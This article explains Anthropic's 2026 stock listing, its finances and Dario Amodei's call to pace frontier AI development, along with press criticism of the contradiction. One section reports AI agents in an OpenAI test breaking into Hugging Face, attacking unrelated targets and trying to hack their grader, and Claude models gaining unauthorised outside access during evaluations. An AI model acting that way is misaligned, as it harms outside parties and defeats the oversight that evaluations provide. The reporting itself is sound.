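# Dario Amodei's AI safety warnings and Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing

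## What was Anthropic offering investors, and when?

Anthropic is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record. In September, while the company was preparing the sale, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI development to slow down. Later that month, reporters found that the company's draft documents for investors described AI as a possible threat to human survival. The press asked how a company could warn of catastrophe from AI while selling shares in an AI business. Part of the answer is what Anthropic was selling and why it needed the money.

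### The company

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. They included Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is now the company's president. According to the Associated Press in The New Indian Express' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), they left to build a company that put safety first more clearly than OpenAI did.

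The same aim appears in the company's legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines that benefit on its cover as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run. An ordinary corporation has no such clause, but the clause does not put safety above profit.

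Anthropic sells access to Claude, which answers questions, writes software and carries out longer tasks for customers. Many developers and companies buy it through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. Consumers matter much less to Anthropic than to OpenAI. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* put business clients at 80% of Anthropic's trade, and forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, against 30% for ChatGPT. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that about 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million over the year to 30 September.

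Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Prokerala's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Private investors valued the company at $183 billion in December 2025, when Fortune (2026) ran a cover story on it. In late May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) noted that this put it above OpenAI for the first time. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street* cites a lower valuation of $900 billion for the same round, from the New York Times. The difference matches the $65 billion of new money, which the higher figure includes.

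### How a share sale works, and what a company may say during one

Anthropic was a private company until November 2026, so the public could not buy its shares on an exchange. An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which anyone can trade them.

To go public in the United States, a company files a registration statement, usually Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. Its main part is the prospectus, which investors are supposed to read before they buy. It describes the company's accounts, its ownership and a long list of risks. SEC staff review the disclosures and ask for changes. They do not judge whether the shares are a good buy, and the cover of every prospectus carries a notice to that effect.

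A company may first submit a draft confidentially to settle the staff's questions out of public view. It must then publish the filing at least 15 days before its roadshow, as Parameter explains. A roadshow is the round of presentations in which executives and their banks pitch the shares to large investors and find out what they would pay. In a video for Anthropic's roadshow, Amodei said that "we can create an age of miracles" if the work goes right, and that the company must manage the technology's risks carefully, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

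US law restricts what a company may say in public during this process. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company may not offer shares to the general public until it has publicly filed a registration statement, and it may not complete a sale until the SEC has declared that statement effective. Between those two points, written offers must be made in a prospectus that meets the legal requirements. Publicity that raises interest in the shares can count as an offer even if it never mentions a price, and the SEC can make the company postpone its sale as a result. Lawyers therefore tell executives to keep quiet, and the months before a listing are informally called the "quiet period".

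There are exceptions. A company may privately sound out large institutional investors and continue its ordinary business announcements. Rule 135 under the Act also permits a bare notice that an offering is planned. Anthropic (2026) relied on that rule on 1 June, in a notice of two short paragraphs with no share count or price. The notice described the filing as giving the company "the option to go public".

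These rules don't forbid a chief executive from writing about AI policy, but they make it risky to promote the company's shares while doing so. This is one reason not to assume that Anthropic's silence on the offering is evasion.

### The timeline

All dates are in 2026.

- 1 June: Anthropic announces that it has confidentially submitted a draft registration statement.
- 15 August: Lipschultz and Metz (2026), of Bloomberg, report from documents that Anthropic is telling prospective investors its second-quarter revenue rose at least 14-fold in a year.
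- 4 September: people familiar with the plans tell Reuters that the prospectus, which they had expected within days, will not be public until late September. The story ran as Gulf Times' *Anthropic IPO launch said to shift towards mid-October* (2026).
- 12 September: Amodei publishes his essay on slowing AI development.
- 28 September: Reuters quotes the prospectus's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", in a story carried as BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).
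- 26 October: Anthropic files its registration statement publicly.
- 2 November: the company files an amendment with results for the third quarter, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, describes in detail.
- 10 November: Anthropic sets a price range of $70 to $78 a share, as reported in ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026).
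- 18 November: Anthropic (2026) prices the shares at $83, and the SEC declares the registration statement effective.
- 19 November: trading begins on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT.
- 20 November: Anthropic (2026) announces that the sale has closed.
- 30 November: Amodei publishes a second essay.

The listing came later than most people had expected. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* said it could come in mid-August if Anthropic moved as fast as SpaceX had. By early September, Reuters' sources expected marketing to start in mid-October and the listing to come days before the midterm elections of 3 November, though Reuters added that companies often move such dates. The listing came more than two weeks after the elections. Reactions to Amodei's essay cannot explain the delay past mid-August, because the Reuters story appeared eight days before the essay. Once the filing was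 public, the process moved quickly. The price range came out 15 days later, on the first day the rules allowed a roadshow to start.

Reporters were able to quote the prospectus four weeks before its release. A confidential submission keeps the draft out of the SEC's public database, but many people outside the SEC hold copies or have seen parts of it, including the company's lawyers and auditors and the banks that will sell the shares. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) counts 22 underwriters on the cover of the October filing. In early September, one of Reuters' sources also expected analysts, including some from banks lending to Anthropic, to meet with the company before the prospectus came out. When the filing appeared, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported that parts of the financial picture had already leaked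 through drafts and pitches to prospective investors. Whose copy Reuters read is not publicly known.

So the September stories were based on a draft that Anthropic could still revise. Even the October version carried the standard notice that its contents are "not complete and may be changed".

### What a buyer got for $83

The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, but Anthropic's founders and a separate trust keep most of the power over the board. Including the banks' option to take extra shares, the offering came to 1.127 billion shares and about $93.5 billion. Inquisitr, citing Axios, reported that this price valued the whole company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. On that basis, the public bought roughly 6% of the company.

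Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months, which Nolan calls one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Very little of that loss was money Anthropic spent.

About $72.4 billion of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If a company borrows $100 on a note that converts into shares worth $100, and the shares triple in value, the company owes the lender something worth $300. Under the accounting treatment that applied to Anthropic's notes, the company records the extra $200 as a loss, although no cash has left the company. Anthropic's reported loss was so large mainly because investors had come to value the company much more highly. Franzen finds a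 further $8.72 billion of noncash charges on other financial instruments, and the two items together slightly exceed the entire net loss.

The operating result is a better measure of what it costs to run the business. Operating expenses were about $17 billion, more than half of it for computing and infrastructure. The operating loss was $693 million, compared with $2.14 billion a year earlier. Operations generated $3.93 billion in net cash, though Anthropic attributed part of the improvement to the timing of payments from customers and to vendors.

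Rijo reports that the November amendment showed third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, more than Anthropic had taken in over the previous six months. After an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, the company returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost it far more than long-term ones, and $2.0 billion in noncash charges for a donation-matching programme.

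### Why a company with $112 billion wanted more

Anthropic had plenty of cash when it filed to go public. *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue* (Blake, 2026) puts its cash at $112.4 billion and the total it had raised over its lifetime at $141.1 billion. Most start-ups with that much cash and a positive operating cash flow would struggle to explain why they needed to raise more by going public.

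The explanation is computing power, or "compute", meaning the chips and data centres that train AI models and run them for customers. Anthropic left the total of its compute commitments blank in the October filing and supplied it in the November amendment. Purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about eight times the cash that Blake reports.

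That sum falls due over two decades, according to Rijo. Spread evenly, it would come to some $45 billion a year, less than Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. But the payments need not be even. Franzen describes one equipment lease with about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, or about $25 billion a year, which is more than five times what the company earned in 2025.

Anthropic's revenue is much less certain than its bills. Four-fifths of first-half revenue came from customers who pay for what they use, and many of them have made no long-term commitment. The infrastructure contracts can require payment for years, even for capacity Anthropic doesn't use. If demand for Claude fell, or if customers moved to a cheaper rival, the company would still owe those payments. It warned investors that missing some obligations could put it in default on other agreements. A large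 reserve helps protect against that, and it probably also helps Anthropic get long contracts, which are cheaper.

Instead of selling shares, Anthropic could have added to its already substantial borrowing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that $42 billion of its chip rent goes onto notes held by the chipmaker Broadcom. The 9% interest compounds instead of falling due in cash, and on the full amount it adds about $3.8 billion in the first year. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Money from selling shares carries no interest and no repayment date. Most founders lose control when they sell shares, but Anthropic's share structure spared its founders most of that loss.

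Anthropic's June notice gave no reason for listing. The company came closest to stating a purpose with its private funding round in May, when chief financial officer Krishna Rao said the money would help it "serve the historic demand we are experiencing" and stay at the research frontier, as quoted in Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. Its need for money had grown by November. EMARKETER expected much of the proceeds of a listing to go on compute.

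The split of the proceeds fits that reading. Existing stockholders sold only about 2% of the shares in the offering, for some $2 billion, so the offering was not mainly a way for insiders to cash out. Anthropic received $91.6 billion before fees. The same week, it raised another $26.0 billion by selling non-voting shares, also at $83, to seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. Together, the two sums more than doubled the cash that Blake reports, to about a quarter of what the company had promised to spend. Some of the $26.0 billion will return to the companies that invested it, since Anthropic had committed to spend $121.3 billion on Google's cloud alone.

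## What did Amodei ask for in September 2026?

Three months into Anthropic's preparations for its share sale, Amodei asked AI companies to limit how fast they make their models more capable, so that the work of keeping those models under control could catch up. He didn't ask anyone to stop training models, and he didn't promise that Anthropic would slow down alone. His only immediate commitment for the company was to let outside evaluators in.

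### The June warnings

Anthropic had made parts of the same case since the spring. In May, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), co-founder Jack Clark put the chance at 60% or more that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. On 4 June, three days after the company announced its confidential filing, Clark and Marina Favaro laid out their evidence in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that Clark wanted lawmakers to know about the idea before they started hearing about it in earnest.

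The idea was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. Favaro and Clark used the term only for the end point, a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. They wrote that AI had not reached that point.

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark cautioned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of quality. They also reported results from a task that Anthropic gives every new model, which is to speed up the same program for training a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved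 a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

Claude was weaker at deciding what to try next. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had made a wrong choice, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and had a separate Claude judge whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. So Claude was doing much of the execution while people still set the direction. Favaro and Clark expected progress to speed up even if that never changed, since most advances in AI come from incremental trial and error.

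Favaro and Clark wrote in their post that they wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and that they expected Anthropic to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. They argued that a pause by one lab would mainly change which lab was ahead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described the post in stronger terms, as urging an industry-wide pause, provided that well-resourced labs in several countries all stopped.

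Anthropic had already acted on that view in February, when, as Nolan reports, it dropped a promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic alone stopped training models.

In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. Anthropic had until then backed transparency rules, which make developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but Amodei judged these no longer enough. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the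 other three. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, but the rules would not require companies to build models more slowly. He thought that tougher measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he didn't want to get ahead of the evidence.

The talk of "pacing" came from an open letter in July. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter, according to *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic endorsed the letter and said its chief executive had signed it, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

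Some people at OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, already held similar views when Amodei published his essay. Six days earlier, on 6 September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, one of OpenAI's leaders, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

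### The resignations

In the week of 8 September, two researchers publicly explained why they had left Anthropic. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). He thought they were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

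On Friday 11 September, Joe Benton, who had worked on a safety team, published his reasons for leaving. He left "to hold AI companies accountable", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Benton described safety researchers who feel trapped because they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on, but less conscientious people will replace them if they stop.

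Staff who stayed at Anthropic backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that current models posed little risk and that he worried about what recursive self-improvement might produce, as reported in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, which seeks ways to supervise AI systems whose output people can't easily check. Speaking for himself, he said that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that commercial pressure is one reason they keep developing it.

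Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about systems that don't exist yet, and nobody can check it against past cases. It is better evidence of what people at Anthropic believe than of what will happen. It is fairly strong evidence of belief, because Coxon and Benton voiced the same fear while attacking their former employer, and their posts are hard to read as promotion for its shares.

An Anthropic spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the benefits and risks of AI. In the quoted remarks, the spokesperson neither endorsed nor disputed Hubinger's 10% figure. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its responsible scaling policy, which it had loosened in February and which sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards.

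The spokesperson also supported a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace its releases of powerful models. This is a smaller commitment than pacing development, because a company that holds back a finished model can still use it internally to build the next one. Hubinger was worried about that internal use.

### Why slow down, and why now?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked companies to make the larger commitment of slowing the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He saw delay as a drawback, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later and he thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also presented the plan as part of the "race to the top", Anthropic's theory that a careful, successful company pulls its rivals towards safer practices. But he wrote that two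 developments in the previous few months had convinced him that investing in safety was not enough without also slowing down.

One was speed. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was starting to happen across the industry. In June, Favaro and Clark had written that recursive self-improvement had not yet happened, partly because they used the term for the end point of the process rather than the process itself. Amodei cited their post as evidence. Its figures support a long acceleration, but they stop in the spring and so can't confirm a jump over the summer.

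The other was an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. During a test, a group of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. ABC News quoted OpenAI's explanation that the system went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Anthropic has reported less severe incidents of its own, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations. Amodei wanted every leading company to behave as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it.

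Amodei argued that the agents' behaviour was already bad enough to cause a catastrophe, and that only their limited abilities kept the damage small. If abilities grew quickly and behaviour didn't improve, the next such incident would be much worse. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with worse to follow as AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

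That puts the forecast window between March and September 2027. Amodei predicted what AI could become capable of, not what it would do, so an intact internet in late 2027 would not prove him wrong. The forecast also depends on the agents' misalignment staying at a similar level, and companies have been trying to reduce it since July. Amodei and people who think a slowdown is unnecessary disagree mainly about whether companies can reduce misalignment as fast as capabilities grow. Amodei's prediction, which concerns economic damage within a year, is much milder than Hubinger's, which concerns extinction within ten years.

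Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a slowdown. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking labs to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense then because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, and studying their alignment was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do show these behaviours, so researchers can now study them. He believed one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent them on alignment.

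This argument is sound for research, since a year of studying the wrong kind of system may teach very little, but it is weaker for institutions. Anthropic noted in its June post that the inspection systems and trust behind the world's arms-control regimes took decades to build. Governments could have started on that work in 2023, whatever the models were like then. The same reasoning could also justify waiting another year, because next year's models will be more informative still. Amodei's reason for not waiting longer is that he thinks models will soon be capable enough to make delay too dangerous.

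### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. In the first, every frontier company gives a team of outside experts ongoing access to its work, much like the access employees have. Amodei's example is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. These embedded evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment in finished models and in the process that trains them.

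Anthropic committed to taking this step immediately and unilaterally, and called on governments to require the same of its rivals. It promised the evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News. Nolan reports that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

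The direct expense would be tiny. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic paying around $400,000. Twenty-five evaluators on that salary would cost $10 million a year, less than a thousandth of what Anthropic spends on its operations. The exposure matters more than the expense, because Anthropic was about to sell shares and was inviting outsiders to look for its worst safety failures and tell the public about them.

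Karpf doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and backs the requirement with heavy fines. If Anthropic's backers pay the evaluators well, the evaluators will depend on the people they are judging. If nobody pays them well, they will sooner or later apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

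Karpf's objection is strong against the voluntary version, because Anthropic could withdraw what it has freely given. It is weaker against Amodei's eventual goal. Karpf takes Amodei to believe that the industry can regulate itself, but in June Amodei had asked for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases, and in September he wanted governments to require Anthropic's rivals to have embedded evaluators.

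The duties Amodei lists do not include stopping a training run or a release, so the only step Anthropic took alone does not by itself slow anything down. He called that step the key to verifying any commitment to pace. Rivals are unlikely to trust an agreement to slow down unless someone independent can check whether each of them is keeping it.

### Coordination among democracies

The slowdown begins with the second step, in which frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". This step requires action from rival companies and the US government. Antitrust law can prohibit competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so the companies may need waivers before they can coordinate, according to ABC News. Anthropic did not commit to any of this unless others join.

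Anthropic has a strong business reason to set that condition. If it slowed down alone, its pay-as-you-go customers could move to a better model elsewhere, while its bills for computing power would stay the same. Customers would have less reason to leave if every leading company slowed down together, though Anthropic would still give up some growth, because new capabilities bring in new uses and customers. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would let developers do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

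Critics focused on that advantage. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and that every part of the plan would benefit the company. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that "frontier" sounds like statesmanship and "functions like a moat". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, describe the call for an antitrust exemption as "a ruse".

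How far the critics are right depends on what the companies would limit. Limiting how fast each company may improve its models would keep the leader ahead, while capping capability until safety work catches up would stop the leader first and let the others close the gap. Amodei's wording, a limit on the rate of progress, is closer to the first, which suits Anthropic. That is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set the limits, though it doesn't make the proposal insincere.

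### Coordination with authoritarian governments

In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states, especially China, so that developers there don't speed up while American companies hold back. Nolan reports that Amodei would start with agreements in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Anthropic can lobby for these agreements but can't make them itself, and proposing them required no sacrifice from the company.

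Amodei's tone had changed since June. The Decoder read his earlier essay as Cold War thinking, in which democracies cooperate with each other and use supply chains and export controls to isolate themselves from autocracies. In September he still wanted to protect the American lead, but he also wanted talks with autocratic governments.

Amodei acknowledged that checking compliance would be hard. Anthropic's June post explains that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and uses general-purpose equipment. A country or company that secretly carries on while the others stop could take the lead. Embedded evaluators would help only in countries whose governments let them in.

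### Pacing and pausing

Under pacing, as Amodei defines it, companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Training and technical progress continue, whereas in a pause developers stop training new frontier models until a date passes or a condition is met. For example, a lab that finishes a model in January might have to study its behaviour and satisfy the evaluators before using it to build the next one. Gains would come less often, but Amodei expected progress to "still seem fast".

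Pacing is easier to accept than a pause because everyone keeps working and customers keep getting better models, but it is harder to verify. An inspector can in principle tell whether a lab has stopped training, but "adequate time" is a matter of judgement, and Amodei's definition gives no rate or threshold. Favaro and Clark wrote in June that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A pacing agreement would need similar terms, or each company could declare that its current speed was already safe.

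### How rivals replied

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. In an X post reproduced by Reece (2026) in *Pacing the frontier*, he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. He also promised independent evaluators with employee-like access. With that promise, OpenAI, then preparing for a possible listing of its own, matched the one step that Anthropic had taken alone. In November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that these fell short of Altman's pledge.

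Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right", according to ABC News. There is less evidence that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, agreed. Trent says he did so within hours, but ABC News and Karpf list favourable replies only from Altman and Musk.

Anyone who endorses a slowdown that starts only when everyone joins gives up nothing until then, including Amodei, who proposed it. Neither Altman nor Musk offered in these posts to slow his own company first.

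## What contradiction did the press see?

Most of the September coverage pointed out that Anthropic was warning of disaster from AI while preparing to sell shares in an AI business. Journalists and commentators made several complaints about this, often without separating them. Some objected to a company profiting from a danger it warns about. Some expected stockholders to demand faster development, or took the warnings for advertising. Others thought that Amodei's proposed rules would protect Anthropic's lead, or that no company should set the pace for its own industry. Each complaint needs its own evidence, and Anthropic could have better answers to some than to others.

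### The coverage

The first reports, on 12 September, covered the essay itself. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) emphasized the extra year or two that Amodei wanted for alignment work. Two days later, Olson (2026) criticized him in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, focusing on his admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

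The share sale became the main subject on 18 September, when Hürriyet Daily News published *Anthropic eyes IPO despite AI safety warnings*. The short, unsigned report from San Francisco opened by contrasting Anthropic, which expected to list within months despite warnings about advanced AI, with OpenAI, which had put off its own listing until 2027. Its only criticism was the word "despite", and it didn't accuse Anthropic of contradicting itself or quote anyone who did.

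A day later, The Irish Times suggested in *Will Anthropic’s $2tn IPO make AI safer or more dangerous?* (2026) that investors' demands could conflict with the safety warnings from inside the industry. This claim differs from Hürriyet's because it concerns what would happen after the listing. Both outlets used a valuation of $2 trillion, which was circulating in the press before Anthropic had set any price.

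At the end of the month, a Reuters story carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA called the draft prospectus's passage on existential risk "an extraordinary warning by a company seeking to profit from the same technology". On 1 October, The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (2026) found a "paradox" in the company's pitch to investors.

The complaint predated the listing, which gave critics a specific date and price to cite. In January, four months before Anthropic's confidential filing, The Atlantic's *Anthropic Is at War With Itself* (Wong, 2026) described a company that warns loudly about AI's dangers but "can't quite bring itself to slow down".

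### Profiting from the danger

The simplest complaint is that Anthropic sells AI while saying that AI could be catastrophic. Nobody disputes either fact, but people disagree about what follows from them.

Karpf's essay of 17 September is the most detailed criticism from that month. He thinks Amodei's concern about AI "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions" because Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". This counts against Amodei only if a delay would have reduced the danger, which is unclear. With $112 billion in cash, Anthropic could have kept training models for some time without listing, and its rivals would have kept training theirs regardless. That cash also weakens any claim that Anthropic had to list in 2026.

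Anthropic's decisions about its models are better evidence than those about its shares. The complaint would be much stronger if the company released a model that its own tests had found too dangerous, or refused a slowdown that its rivals had accepted. The closest known example is its decision in February to drop its promise not to train a model without guaranteed safety measures. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would help nobody. That defence depends on whether having a careful company at the frontier makes AI safer.

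Asking for a rule that binds everyone is consistent with declining to follow it alone. A carmaker can campaign for speed limits and still sell fast cars, because one manufacturer's restraint wouldn't slow the drivers of other cars. The carmaker would be hypocritical if it worked against the limit in private or broke it once it was law.

Disclosure rules also help explain the warning in the prospectus. Hürriyet Daily News pointed out that companies must disclose known business risks before they go public. Anthropic's leaders had talked about catastrophic risk for years, so if the prospectus had omitted it and the harm had then occurred, investors could have sued. The warning is therefore weak evidence of whether the company is sincere. The September essay is different, because no law required Amodei to write it.

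### Pressure from stockholders

In September, before Anthropic had public stockholders, The Irish Times worried about the pressure they would put on the company. By November, the Associated Press reported that Anthropic now faced pressure from shareholders to "wring profits" from technology that its own leaders had called an existential threat.

If Anthropic finishes a model and its safety staff want three more months to study it, the company would lose three months of sales while still paying for computing power, and investors can mark down the shares the same day. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to check whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. That advice is sensible for an investor, but it treats safeguards as something that might lower the share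 price.

To prove the charge, critics would need a case in which Anthropic cut a test short, released a model early or dropped a commitment, and some record that it did so because of stockholders' demands. A lawsuit over a safety delay would show that the pressure exists, but not that the directors gave in to it.

In November, commentator Olson (2026) made nearly the opposite complaint in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way*, objecting that the company seemed to want Wall Street's money "without giving investors much say in how it's run". If that is right, stockholders can't easily force Anthropic to hurry by voting, but they still have some influence because they can sell their shares. A falling share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and would shrink the wealth of employees who own stock.

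It is also hard to separate the effect of the listing from existing pressures. Anthropic already had compute bills, customers who could leave for a better model, and private investors who wanted a return. An AI-generated summary that The Straits Times ran with the Reuters story describes the draft prospectus as emphasising continuous releases of new models to stay competitive. A private company with the same bills and rivals would also have had that reason to hurry, but the listing adds a public share price that reacts to delays.

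Amodei acknowledged the strain on the first day of trading, when he told CNBC that safety and progress were among the "central tensions at the heart of the company", according to the Associated Press. He compared AI's recent acceleration to a driver who had been going 60 miles per hour and suddenly could go 200. Pacing, he said, would mean driving at 90 and using the rest of the gain to build models in the right way. By those figures, paced development would run at less than half the available speed but still be 50% faster than before. Investors could easily accept that, which may be one reason he can ask for it as the head of a listed company.

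OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told CNBC on 15 September that slower releases of advanced models would not hurt the company's business or revenue growth, because so much intelligence was already available. If she is right, stockholders have less reason to resist a slowdown than critics fear. But a finance chief whose company is looking for new money would be expected to say this, and Friar was talking about releases, which are easier to delay than development.

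In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), critics said the listing would test Anthropic's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. Amodei had said at the opening bell that an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start. That history is weak evidence of how Anthropic will act now, because it had no public stockholders until that morning.

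### Warnings as advertising

Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) explains the term as "hyping its own products as so good that they're bad". For example, a company that announces its model can break into almost any computer system is warning the public, but it is also telling every software firm that the model is very good at reading code. Bloomberg raised the accusation in June, after noting that Anthropic had suggested a slowdown only days after filing to go public.

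The best evidence for the charge would be internal messages in which marketing staff plan the warnings or executives call them false. Outside tests could also support it by showing that Anthropic's models fall well short of the dangers the company describes. Timing is weaker evidence. The June post came three days after the confidential filing, but the warnings and the complaints about them began before the filing. When Amodei proposed binding rules that month, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted "a new set of accusations" that the company was using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy, wording that shows critics had made the accusation before.

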